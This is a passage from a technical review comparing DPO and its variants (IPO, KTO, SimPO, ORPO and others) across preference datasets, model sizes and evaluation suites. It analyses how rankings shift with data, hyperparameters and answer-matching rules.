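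IPO accounts for much of the change in ranking. It ties with DPO on TL;DR but trails it by 18 points on HH-RLHF, where it barely improves on the starting model. The choice of 200 prompts can't explain a gap that large. KTO stays about the same distance behind DPO, at 12 points on TL;DR and 10 on HH-RLHF. It rises from fifth place to second only because the methods above it on TL;DR do worse on HH-RLHF.

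For a team that already uses DPO, the result is more stable than the correlation suggests. Under the 7B judge, no direct method beats DPO on either dataset. Under the 2B judge, IPO leads DPO by 4 points on TL;DR but trails it by 19 on HH-RLHF, so a team that switched to IPO after testing it on summaries would have got worse results on dialogues.

IPO ranks 13th of 18 on HH-RLHF under the 7B judge, although the paper's abstract lists it among the methods that performed consistently at the top. The abstract also lists best-of-N cloning, which trains a model to imitate the best of several of its own answers and drops from 68% to 58%.

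It is harder to say why IPO fell. According to the theory, IPO has an advantage where labels are predictable, so its fall would make sense if people agreed more about summaries than about dialogues, but Spangher and colleagues did not measure agreement. Another possible explanation is how they picked the best runs. Their first filter combined the reward with a ROUGE score, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. This overlap is a reasonable measure of quality for summaries but a poor one for conversational replies, so the filter may have discarded better IPO runs on HH-RLHF.

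DPO may also have had an advantage in its data. The paper describes its version of DPO as online, meaning that it collects new preferences during training, but does not describe IPO or KTO this way. On HH-RLHF, IPO, GPO and SLiC finish within three points of one another, which is roughly what Tang and colleagues' argument implies for losses of one family. DPO belongs to the same family, yet it finishes 17 points above the best of them. If only DPO trained on fresh pairs, those pairs explain its lead better than its formula does. They do not explain why SLiC also finishes 21 points behind IPO on TL;DR.

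The losses also don't seem to match the standard formulas exactly. On TL;DR, DPO did best with its own β at 0. The standard DPO loss is constant at that value, so the model would learn nothing from it, and β must control something else in this version. The experiment also used human labels at least partly through the reward model, which smooths out individual disagreements and mistakes, so it is a weak test of whether KTO works better than DPO on noisy human labels. The 18 methods did not include ORPO or SimPO, so the experiment can't show whether the winner on UltraFeedback would also win on human preferences.

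### The same training for every loss

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, included both. They compared eight losses on three kinds of preference data:

- 73,396 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, with GPT-4o comparing the trained models' summaries with the dataset's own on 500 posts;
- 61,135 pairs from UltraFeedback, with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard as the main tests;
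- 52,864 pairs of step-by-step mathematics solutions from a dataset called UltraInteract, with six mathematics tests that need no judge model.

All the losses were trained on pairs fixed in advance, so none had the benefit of fresh ones. The experiments covered DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and four losses that include a separate term for each answer. APO-Zero is the version of APO that raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. NCA and ASFT do much the same with different formulas. Cal-DPO keeps DPO's comparison and adds a target for each answer's log-ratio, $+1/(2\beta)$ for the chosen answer and $-1/(2\beta)$ for the rejected one.

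ORPO and ASFT normally merge SFT with preference training, and neither has a β. To compare them fairly with the other losses, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave every loss the same separate SFT stage, removed the SFT term from ORPO and ASFT, and multiplied the log-odds in both by a β. They then tried at least six values of β for each loss, in most cases with several learning rates.

The change improved ORPO considerably. In a preliminary test on Llama 3.1 8B with UltraFeedback, the original one-stage ORPO had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, while the two-stage version without the SFT term reached 24.1%. DPO reached 23.4%, so the original ORPO would rank far below DPO and the revised version about level with it. Keeping the SFT term after a separate SFT stage gave only 13.4%. According to the theory, this term should help when the starting model is weak and the chosen answers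 are good. Here the model had already trained on the same chosen answers during SFT, so it had little left to learn from them.

The next table gives the best result for each loss, in percent. The summary column shows win rates, the UltraFeedback columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics columns show average accuracies.

| Loss | TL;DR, Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback, Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 7B | Mathematics, Qwen2.5 14B |
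|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 22.2 | 24.0 |
| DPO | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 28.9 | 31.5 |
| ORPO (revised) | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 29.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 28.4 | 30.8 |
| NCA | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 28.6 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 29.4 | 31.0 |
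| ASFT | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 29.0 | 30.8 |

The first two result columns come closest to isolating the effect of the preference data, because the models in both start from Llama 3.2 3B. The SFT data and the tests still differ, since AlpacaEval doesn't suit a model trained to summarize Reddit posts. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.73. APO-Zero and NCA are the two best losses on summaries and the two worst on UltraFeedback.

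This reversal hardly matters in practice. Apart from ASFT, all the losses are within 2.4 points of one another on TL;DR, and all eight are within 1.1 points on UltraFeedback. A team that chose APO-Zero because of its result on summaries would lose about a point on AlpacaEval 2. Training with any of the eight losses gains at least 51 points on TL;DR over stopping after SFT. The summarization task may be too easy to separate good losses, since the models beat the dataset's own summaries nine times out of ten.

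The larger models show a clearer pattern. Across all eight losses, the ranking on UltraFeedback with Llama 8B has a correlation of 0.79 with the ranking on mathematics with Qwen 14B. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO take the first four places in both rankings, but the correlation within those four is −0.2. DPO is last of the four on UltraFeedback and first on mathematics. So the division into a better and a worse group held when the data, model family and test all changed, but the order within the better group did not.

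SimPO's results show that an exact rank can mean little. It ranks last of the four losses on mathematics at both model sizes. On the 14B model it trails DPO by 1.3 points on average, but about 0.9 of those points come from a single test, Minerva, where SimPO scores 18.2% and DPO scores 23.7%. The two losses are almost level on MATH500 and AMC23. Without Minerva, SimPO would have looked much closer to DPO on this dataset.

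The experiment also shows the danger of reusing one dataset's settings on another. SimPO did best with a β of 1 or 2 on UltraFeedback, 0.5 on TL;DR and 20 on mathematics. The revised ORPO's best β fell from between 0.2 and 0.7 on UltraFeedback to 0.005 or less on mathematics. DPO's was 0.003 for Llama 8B on UltraFeedback and 0.05 for Qwen 14B on mathematics. The best values for UltraFeedback and mathematics thus differ by a factor of ten or more, although the models changed as well as the data. A researcher who trained on mathematics with the settings from each method's UltraFeedback paper would mostly be ranking the methods by how badly those settings fit.

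### Comparing answers in pairs or one at a time

Gorbatovski and colleagues divide the losses into two groups by whether they compare the two answers or treat each alone. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, which they call pairwise, depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four, called pointwise, push the chosen answer's score up and the rejected one's down separately. In their results, this distinction matters much more than whether the score is a log-ratio to the reference model, as in DPO, or the log-odds of the answer, as in ORPO.

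ORPO and ASFT make the distinction easy to see, because they use the same score. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the length-normalized probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Without the SFT term and with β at 1, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{ASFT}} = -\log\big[p_w(1-p_l)\big], \qquad L_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log\frac{p_w(1-p_l)}{p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)}$$

If the chosen answer has odds of 4 to 1 and the rejected one 2 to 1, dividing both odds by four gives 1 to 1 and 1 to 2. The ORPO loss stays at 0.41 because the chosen answer's odds are still twice the rejected one's, but the ASFT loss falls from 1.32 to 1.10. ASFT therefore rewards the model for lowering the odds of both answers together, even though the ratio between them has not changed.

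In general, pointwise losses encourage a model to shift the scores of all answers to a prompt up or down, and pairwise losses do not. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that these shifts take up capacity the model could use to correct pairs it still ranks wrongly. They call the average score of the answers to a prompt its bias. They suggest that a small model on a hard task has too little capacity to remove the bias, so the two kinds of loss perform alike. A strong model on an easy task has enough capacity to remove it and learn the ranking too. Pointwise losses would therefore do worse than pairwise losses only between these two extremes.

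The best evidence comes from pairs of losses that share a score and differ only in how they use it. The comparison also includes two scores from other papers. AlphaPO changes the shape of a length-normalized score, and the forward-KL score depends on the ratio of the reference model's probability to the trained model's.

| Score | Data and model | Pairwise loss | Pointwise loss |
|---|---|---|---|
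| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | TL;DR, Llama 3B | 90.2 | 87.2 |
| Log-odds | UltraFeedback, Llama 3B | 10.7 | 10.6 |
| Log-odds | UltraFeedback, Llama 8B | 28.3 | 20.8 |
| Log-odds | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 29.7 | 29.0 |
| Log-odds | Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 32.8 | 30.8 |
| AlphaPO | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 29.5 | 29.2 |
| AlphaPO | Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 31.6 | 29.2 |
| Forward KL | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 26.7 | 26.4 |
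| Forward KL | Mathematics, Qwen 14B | 28.4 | 27.5 |

The pairwise loss scores higher in all nine rows, across three kinds of data, though some of the gaps are tiny. No ranking of individual losses has held on as many kinds of data. On Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback, every pairwise loss also beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For Llama 8B, of the 70 ways to split the eight losses into two groups of four, the split into pairwise and pointwise gives the largest gap on every benchmark tested.

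Still, the last two rows show that a bad enough score can hurt results more than using a pointwise loss instead of a pairwise one. The pairwise forward-KL loss reaches 28.4% on Qwen 14B, below every pointwise loss in the main table. The claim that scores hardly matter holds for the log-ratio and the log-odds, which other researchers had already chosen because they work.

I would also be slower to accept the explanation than the pattern.

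The toy experiment behind this explanation used a very small network that scored pairs of numbers, with and without an artificial bias for some prompts. Without the bias, all the losses were equally accurate. With it, the gap between the two kinds of loss was clearest at three hidden units and disappeared above four. This result fits the explanation well, but nobody has measured the difficulty of a task separately from the size of the gap on real data, so developers can't yet use the explanation to predict whether a new dataset falls in the middle range.

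KTO was not among the eight losses. It is pointwise by the same definition, because it scores each answer against a baseline shared by all prompts, and shifting all the scores for one prompt changes its loss. If the pattern extends to KTO, it should trail DPO on paired data once the task is hard enough to separate methods. KTO did trail DPO by 10 and 12 points in the experiments of Spangher and colleagues, but DPO was trained there on new preferences collected during training, and the bias argument covers only fixed pairs.

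APO-Zero's results also fit poorly with the theory of when to raise the chosen answer's probability. The Llama 8B starting model won only 10.3% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, so UltraFeedback's chosen answers were probably better than its own. APO-Zero is meant for this case, but it still scored 3.7 points lower than DPO.

The amount of SFT data also affected the ranking of the losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat before applying each loss to UltraFeedback. Between 1% and 5%, DPO and IPO did best, perhaps because both are constrained by a reference model. At 3%, the pointwise ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO. Above 5%, the pairwise losses generally led again, and 5 to 10% of the data was enough to reach at least 95% of the score achieved with all of it.

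### Mathematics with scrambled digits

Datasets built for a single task can test the theory more precisely, because their makers control how the two answers differ. For *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) built pairs from the 7,473 arithmetic training problems in GSM8K. Each prompt contains a problem and the first few steps of its solution. The chosen answer is the correct next step, and the rejected answer is the same step with every digit replaced by a random one. They trained Falcon2-11B, an open model, on these pairs and tested it on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems.

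| Training | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 54.7% |
| SFT on the correct steps | 55.4% |
| DPO | 58.9% |
| IPO | 56.4% |
| ORPO | 55.4% |
| KTO | 54.6% |

DPO scores highest, and KTO does no better than the untrained base model. Lahlou and colleagues report tuning each method extensively, so poor tuning of the variants is not an obvious explanation for DPO's lead. With this number of problems, DPO's 2.5-point lead over IPO could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for its 4.3-point lead over KTO.

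These pairs have the most predictable labels of any dataset discussed here, because the rejected step always has the wrong digits and the label doesn't depend on anyone's taste. IPO's cap on the margin should therefore have given it an advantage, but it came second. The two answers in a pair are also nearly identical, which is when likelihood displacement is most likely and an SFT term should protect the model. ORPO has such a term, but it scored the same as SFT alone. KTO came last, which fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' expectation that DPO would do better on clean preferences. The results don't support the other two predictions, though one run per loss on one model can't refute them.

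The choice of rejected answers mattered at least as much as the choice of loss. Lahlou and colleagues also had smaller models write the rejected steps, then scrambled the digits in them. DPO scored 53.7% with steps from Gemma 2B, 5.2 points below its result with the simple scheme and lower than the score of any loss in the table. With steps from Llama 7B, it scored 56.1%. Comparing DPO on the Gemma pairs with KTO on the original pairs would have ranked KTO first.

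Gorbatovski and colleagues included GSM8K among the six tests for their mathematics runs, and the gaps on it were much smaller than in *PORT*. DPO, IPO and the revised ORPO scored within 0.7 points of one another on Qwen 7B and within 0.8 on Qwen 14B, while DPO scored 3.5 points above ORPO in *PORT*. The two papers used different preference pairs, models and versions of ORPO, so we can't tell which of these differences caused the larger gap. DPO was at or near the top in both.

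### Emotional support and personal style

There is less evidence from single tasks outside mathematics. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in which a model comforts a distressed person in *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*. Starting with 100 dialogues, they used a search procedure to try different supportive strategies at each turn, such as asking a question or offering reassurance. A language model scored the results for empathy, information, naturalness and strategy. They used high-scoring turns as chosen answers and low-scoring alternatives as rejected ones.

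They trained three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on these pairs, mainly with DPO, and report that other preference losses, including ORPO and SimPO, also beat SFT consistently. This result is more useful for deciding whether to do preference training on such data than for choosing a loss.

The dataset does have two properties that should make the losses perform differently. Its chosen answers are about 27% longer than its rejected ones, which should help SimPO relative to DPO if the tests correct for length. Its labels are also noisier for some qualities than for others. When people compared 100 of the pairs, they preferred the chosen answer's strategy in 61% of cases and the rejected one's in 15%, but on empathy the figures were 46% and 33%. A single measure of label noise would miss this difference.

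Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, study how to imitate the style of individual users. They report that DPO was more stable and performed better than its variants in this setting, so they built their own method on DPO. They didn't examine the variants further, so this is a preliminary check and not a full comparison. Still, their data is very unlike UltraFeedback, because the better answer in it is the one that suits a particular person.

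Jin and colleagues argue mainly about which pairs to train on. Earlier methods sampled several answers and took the most likely as chosen and the least likely as rejected. Jin and colleagues show that, under simplifying assumptions, the first DPO step on a pair improves the model in proportion to $q^+ - q^-$, the difference in how well the two answers suit the user. If the more likely answer suits the user less, that difference is negative and DPO makes the model worse while its loss falls. A different loss would not solve this problem, because IPO and SimPO would also raise the wrong answer relative to the right one.

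### Each variant's position against DPO

The table below shows each variant's score minus DPO's, in percentage points, so a positive number means that the variant beat DPO. The Gemma rows come from Spangher and colleagues under the 7B judge, the Falcon row from Lahlou and colleagues, and the Qwen, Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.2 rows from Gorbatovski and colleagues. The OpenAssistant row repeats the GPT-4 verdicts in the KTO paper, and the last row comes from the SimPO paper's Llama-3-Base setting.

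| Preference data | Starting model | Best loss of those shown | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Gemma 2B | DPO and IPO | 0 | −12 | | |
| HH-RLHF | Gemma 2B | DPO | −18 | −10 | | |
| TL;DR | Llama 3.2 3B | SimPO | +0.2 | | −1.0 | +0.4 |
| Mathematics solutions | Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | −0.2 | | −0.5 | −1.3 |
| Mathematics solutions | Qwen2.5 14B | DPO | −0.5 | | 0.0 | −1.3 |
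| GSM8K steps, scrambled digits | Falcon2 11B | DPO | −2.5 | −4.3 | −3.5 | |
| OpenAssistant | Mistral 7B | KTO | | +5.2 | | |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | −0.2 | | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3.1 8B | ORPO | +1.4 | | +1.4 | +0.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Llama 3 8B | SimPO | −3.8 | −4.0 | −6.0 | +3.8 |

The seven rows on other data contain 17 comparisons with DPO. A variant leads DPO by more than half a point in only one, which comes from the paper that introduced KTO. The ORPO paper's test on HH-RLHF would be a second exception, though ORPO came out ahead only with the largest model. That test is not in the table because it counted direct wins between ORPO and DPO. Independent researchers have not found a variant that clearly beats DPO on any of these datasets.

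SimPO's smaller lead over DPO on other preference data doesn't show that the lead is peculiar to UltraFeedback, because most of it also disappeared when Gorbatovski and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback. SimPO's own paper reports leads of 3.8 to 6.4 points. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiments, SimPO led by 0.8 points on Llama 3.1 8B and was slightly behind DPO on Llama 3.2 3B. On the other preference data, it is 0.4 points ahead on summaries and 1.3 points behind on mathematics.

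## Experiments that change the starting model, its size or the evaluation suite

SimPO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback fell from several points to less than one when a different team ran the comparison, so preference data can't be the only thing that affects rankings. The starting model, its size and the evaluation suite may also affect them. If changing any of these reorders the variants as much as changing the dataset does, a different ranking on a new dataset is weak evidence that the dataset caused the change.

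### Three starting models, one set of pairs

In *Insights into Alignment*, Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B on the usual UltraFeedback pairs with DPO, KTO, IPO and CPO. They started from the pretrained model, from the same model after SFT on UltraChat, and from Mistral's own instruction-tuned release. Like ORPO, CPO needs no reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer. The table gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

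| Starting model | DPO | KTO | CPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no SFT | 4.92 | 6.10 | 6.06 | 3.11 |
| After SFT on UltraChat | 6.75 | 6.65 | 6.40 | 6.18 |
| Instruction-tuned | 7.51 | 7.51 | 7.08 | 7.60 |

IPO ranks last with two of the starting models and first with the third. The ranking after SFT has a rank correlation of 0.4 with the ranking without SFT and −0.3 with the ranking on the instruction-tuned model. Some of these changes in rank involve nearly tied scores on MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. DPO and KTO are about a tenth of a point apart after SFT, and IPO is about a tenth of a point from both on the instruction-tuned model. The gaps are far larger without SFT, where KTO and CPO beat DPO by more than a point and IPO by about three.

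A pretrained model doesn't yet answer like an assistant, and CPO's SFT term trains it directly to imitate the chosen answers. KTO has no such term, but Ethayarajh and colleagues also found that it beat DPO on Llama models without SFT. IPO's collapse may come from its regularization value, which Saeidi and colleagues kept at 0.1 throughout. That value sets IPO's target margin at 5 nats. Such a tight target should do little harm when the model already writes good chat answers, but a lot when it still has to learn how. This would also explain why IPO did well on the instruction-tuned model, but testing the idea would require runs with other regularization values.

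The same models rank differently on GSM8K.

| Starting model | DPO | KTO | CPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no SFT | 36.0% | 42.2% | 34.2% | 19.9% |
| After SFT on UltraChat | 30.6% | 34.7% | 27.9% | 31.3% |
| Instruction-tuned | 33.6% | 38.3% | 38.5% | 38.1% |

Without SFT, DPO scores almost two points out of ten lower on MT-Bench but more than five percentage points higher on GSM8K. Whether a developer concludes from these two DPO models that SFT helps therefore depends on whether they care about conversation or arithmetic. KTO is the most stable method here, since it ranks first on two models and finishes 0.2 points behind CPO on the third. It also ranked first on GSM8K in its own paper, with much the same recipe.

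Saeidi and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that KTO consistently outperforms the other methods from all three starting models. On MT-Bench, DPO beats KTO after SFT, and IPO beats KTO on the instruction-tuned model. One of their tables also understates DPO's average on seven reasoning tests after SFT. It lists 65.6, the lowest of the four methods, but the seven scores in that row average 68.3, which puts DPO second, half a point behind KTO.

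The amount of training data may also have affected the ranking. After SFT, all four methods scored highest on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the dataset's approximately 63,000 pairs. A comparison on the full dataset therefore partly measures how much each method's score drops when it is trained on more pairs than it needs.

### Qwen models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters

The largest reordering in any of these experiments appeared when the model's size changed. For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) built OXRL, a framework in which 51 training methods share all code except the loss, and used it for about 240 runs. The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, at four sizes. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the GSM8K training problems, while SFT used the dataset's reference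 solutions. Li updated all the weights in models with up to 3 billion parameters, but the 7B runs used LoRA, which saves memory by freezing the model and training small matrices added to it.

The table gives accuracy on the GSM8K test problems, in percent.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
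| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO ranks last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7B. Among the four preference losses, the rank correlation between 1.5B and 7B is −0.8. Li calls this a complete reversal, but it is only nearly complete, because IPO ranks above KTO at both sizes. Unlike SimPO, SFT does better at the smaller size. It beats every preference loss at 1.5B but adds only 0.6 points at 7B, perhaps because a 7B model already writes solutions about as good as the reference ones.

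The resulting advice is to use SFT for models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and SimPO with LoRA from 7 billion, and not to trust a ranking made at 3 billion or below for a larger model. The caution about rankings is sensible in any case, but the case for SimPO at 7 billion is much weaker because several factors other than size could explain why it ranked first.

### What put SimPO first at 7B

SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points at 7B. With 1,319 test problems, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points if we treat the scores as independent. The lead is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, a gap that often arises by chance.

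That calculation accounts for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. Li found that the data sampler had ignored the random seed, so repeated runs of a supervised loss were almost always identical. The zero spread reported for SimPO at 7B is therefore not evidence of its stability. Li fixed the bug and retrained the 1.5B models with three working seeds each. SimPO's score dropped from 43.4% in the original run to an average of 38.7%, and DPO's from 51.2% to 49.1%. Li did not retrain the 7B models, so each 7B score effectively comes from one run. SimPO's 4.7-point drop at 1.5B is more than twice its lead at 7B.

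How the test program reads an answer matters even more. The scores above use strict matching, which accepts a number only in the required format. Li also reports a flexible score, which accepts a number found elsewhere in the answer.

| Training | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 85.8% | 81.0% |

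With flexible matching, SimPO falls to fourth and DPO leads it by 4.0 points, or about 2.8 standard errors. This is stronger evidence for DPO than the other matching rule gives for SimPO. Flexible matching also makes SimPO the worst preference loss at both 1.5B and 7B and raises the rank correlation between the two sizes from −0.8 to 0.4, so most of the reversal depends on the rule for reading numbers in the models' answers.

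Li attributes SimPO's high strict score to exceptionally good formatting and suggests that training without a reference model encourages it. But good formatting alone would make the two scores equal. SimPO's flexible score is lower, so the program must sometimes find the right number under the strict rule and a wrong one under the flexible rule. That could happen if the SimPO model gives its answer in the required format and then keeps writing, so that the flexible rule picks up a later number, and a user might not regard that as better formatting.

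Format also makes the 3B results hard to use. The untrained 3B model scores 10.7% with strict matching, far below the 1.5B model, but 62.9% with flexible matching. In the original runs, SFT and DPO raised its strict score, but all three methods lowered its flexible score, to 44.3% for SFT, 42.9% for DPO and 40.6% for SimPO. Training therefore taught the model some of the required format but made it get fewer problems right.

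To test whether model size or LoRA caused the reversal, Li repeated SFT, DPO and SimPO at 3B with LoRA and got almost the same strict scores as with full training. But most answers failed on format, so the comparison can't show much about how LoRA affects the losses, which weakens the argument that size was the cause. Full training at 7B, the fourth combination needed to separate the two, was too expensive to run. SimPO also scores exactly 6.90% at 3B with both kinds of training, and SFT's LoRA score of 18.04% is identical to that of its original full run. Such matches are surprising for models trained so differently, so this comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it. If each model wrote its own preference pairs, the data also changed with model size.

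### SimPO's settings in the OXRL study

SimPO may have done poorly on the small models because its $\beta$ was too low. Li lists $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ for SimPO, while Meng and colleagues advise a $\beta$ between 2.0 and 2.5 and a $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1.5. Li used the same $\beta$ for DPO, IPO and KTO, where 0.1 is a common default, but such values don't carry over to SimPO because it averages log-probabilities over tokens.

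SimPO's loss asks the chosen answer to lead the rejected one by $\gamma/\beta$ in average log-probability per token. Under the advice of Meng and colleagues this lead is between 0.2 and 0.75 nats. In the OXRL study it is 5 nats, so a typical token of the chosen answer would have to be about 150 times as likely as a typical token of the rejected one. The setting also controls how soon training moves on from a pair that the model already orders correctly. If $d$ is the current lead in nats per token, the pair's weight in the update is proportional to

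$$\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$$

With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, this weight falls from 0.62 at the start to 0.18 once the lead reaches one nat per token. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls only to 0.60, so SimPO keeps pushing apart answers that the model already separates, and it has no reference model to keep the trained model close to its starting point. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO on mathematics, the best $\beta$ was 20, or 200 times the value in the OXRL study.

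Li writes that the separate test of 20 variants used each method's published defaults. SimPO averaged 38.2% there and 38.7% in the main comparison at the same size, so it probably ran with the same settings both times, and they are not the ones its authors recommend. The low scores at 0.5B and 1.5B are therefore poor evidence against SimPO. The settings don't explain why it did so well at 7B under strict matching, unless LoRA made them less harmful there. Running SimPO at 1.5B with $\beta = 2$ would take little compute and would show how much of the reversal is due to this one setting.

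### Twenty losses at 1.5 billion parameters

For the variant test, Li trained the 1.5B model five times with each of 20 losses (DPO and 19 variants) and compared each variant's GSM8K accuracy with DPO's. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about one of the 19 comparisons would appear significant by chance even if all the losses were equal. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.26%. The table shows the variants most relevant here.

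| Loss | Mean accuracy | Spread between runs (standard deviation) | Difference from DPO | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9% | 0.6 | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6% | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4% | 0.8 | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | 52.2% | 1.6 | +2.4 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.4% | 1.6 | +1.7 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 50.5% | 2.1 | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8% | 2.3 | | |
| SimPO | 38.2% | 2.1 | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

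No variant significantly beats DPO, and only SimPO is significantly worse. Li concludes that modifying the loss changes scores by about one point and that developers can safely use plain DPO. He compares this result to an earlier controlled test of generative adversarial networks, a family of image generators, in which most proposed losses also failed to beat the original.

The test was too small to support the claim that the losses are nearly equal. With five runs per method, a variant whose runs vary by two points has to beat DPO by almost six points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would matter to most developers, but it counts as a null result. The paper states that the design has 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, but the power for a single comparison is about 20%, and the correction reduces it further.

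The five runs may not have been independent either. Li reports that 12 of the 20 losses ended at exactly the same value under all five seeds, which suggests the same sampler bug. Yet the results show some spread in accuracy for every loss, and identical training followed by deterministic decoding should have produced identical accuracies. If some of the runs were copies, the p-values are unreliable.

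One point is too low an estimate even on the study's own numbers. IPO, KTO and DPO are 3.2 points apart in the main comparison at 1.5B, and the four preference losses are 5.6 points apart at 7B. The estimate also leaves out SimPO's 11.5-point deficit. That deficit may come from SimPO's settings, but a developer who copied those settings would see it too.

There may be a pattern near the top of the ranking. ORPO, CPO, DPOP and Cal-DPO all finished above DPO, and each has a term that directly supports the chosen answer's probability. In DPOP this term is a penalty, according to Liu and colleagues' survey. Plain SFT also did well at this size, so losses resembling SFT could plausibly benefit from the same data. The theory predicts this benefit for weak starting models with good chosen answers. However, the four methods were grouped after the results were known, and none of their leads over DPO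 is significant by Li's standard. Li found no systematic advantage for any category in his own classification.

### From a 19-point gap to a tie

The OXRL study also measured how well a ranking holds on other tests. Li took five of the 1.5B models trained on GSM8K and tested them on MATH, a set of 5,000 harder competition problems. One of the five was trained with SGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several solutions to each problem and rewards the better ones.

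| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SGRPO | 58.0% | 26.6% |
| SFT | 54.4% | 27.0% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 26.6% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 26.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 26.7% |

The gap between the best and worst methods shrinks from 19.3 points to 0.5 on MATH. Li notes that SimPO rises from last to second and that the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.0. But the standard error of a single MATH score here is about 0.6 points, larger than the entire gap, so the MATH scores don't give a usable ranking.

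The choice of loss also made little difference outside mathematics. On three common-sense and science tests, the trained 1.5B models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5%, and the untrained model scored 59.3%. At 7B, the losses differed by at most 0.7 points on those tests, compared with 9.4 points under strict matching on GSM8K, the task the models had trained for.

The zero correlation between GSM8K and MATH therefore reflects near-ties between the losses, and a developer who chose a loss by its GSM8K rank would lose almost nothing on MATH. General-purpose preference data such as UltraFeedback should affect a wider range of tests than arithmetic pairs do, so models trained on it with different losses could still score differently across a broad evaluation suite.

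### The SimPO settings on a different evaluation suite

Liu and colleagues ran that broader comparison for their survey. They followed the set-up of Meng and colleagues, with the same four starting models and preference data built from UltraFeedback, but evaluated the results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. This suite combines IFEval with tests of multi-step reasoning, competition mathematics, graduate-level science and professional knowledge, all of which have known right answers, and it uses no judge model. The next table shows the average over the suite's six tests. Its last row compares the ranking of the five losses in each column with their ranking by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in the SimPO paper.

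| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.4 | 34.9 | 31.9 | 38.6 |
| DPO | 26.8 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 38.2 |
| IPO | 26.5 | 34.0 | 34.4 | 38.2 |
| KTO | 28.6 | 34.0 | 34.8 | 37.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6 | 32.6 | 34.5 | 37.3 |
| SimPO | 26.4 | 33.7 | 34.7 | 37.8 |
| Rank correlation with AlpacaEval 2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

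SimPO won on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, but on this suite it wins in none and trails DPO in three. The SimPO paper's most consistent result therefore disappears when only the tests change. The gaps between SimPO and DPO are only 0.4 to 0.8 points in either direction, so the two are better described as tied on this suite than as reversed in rank.

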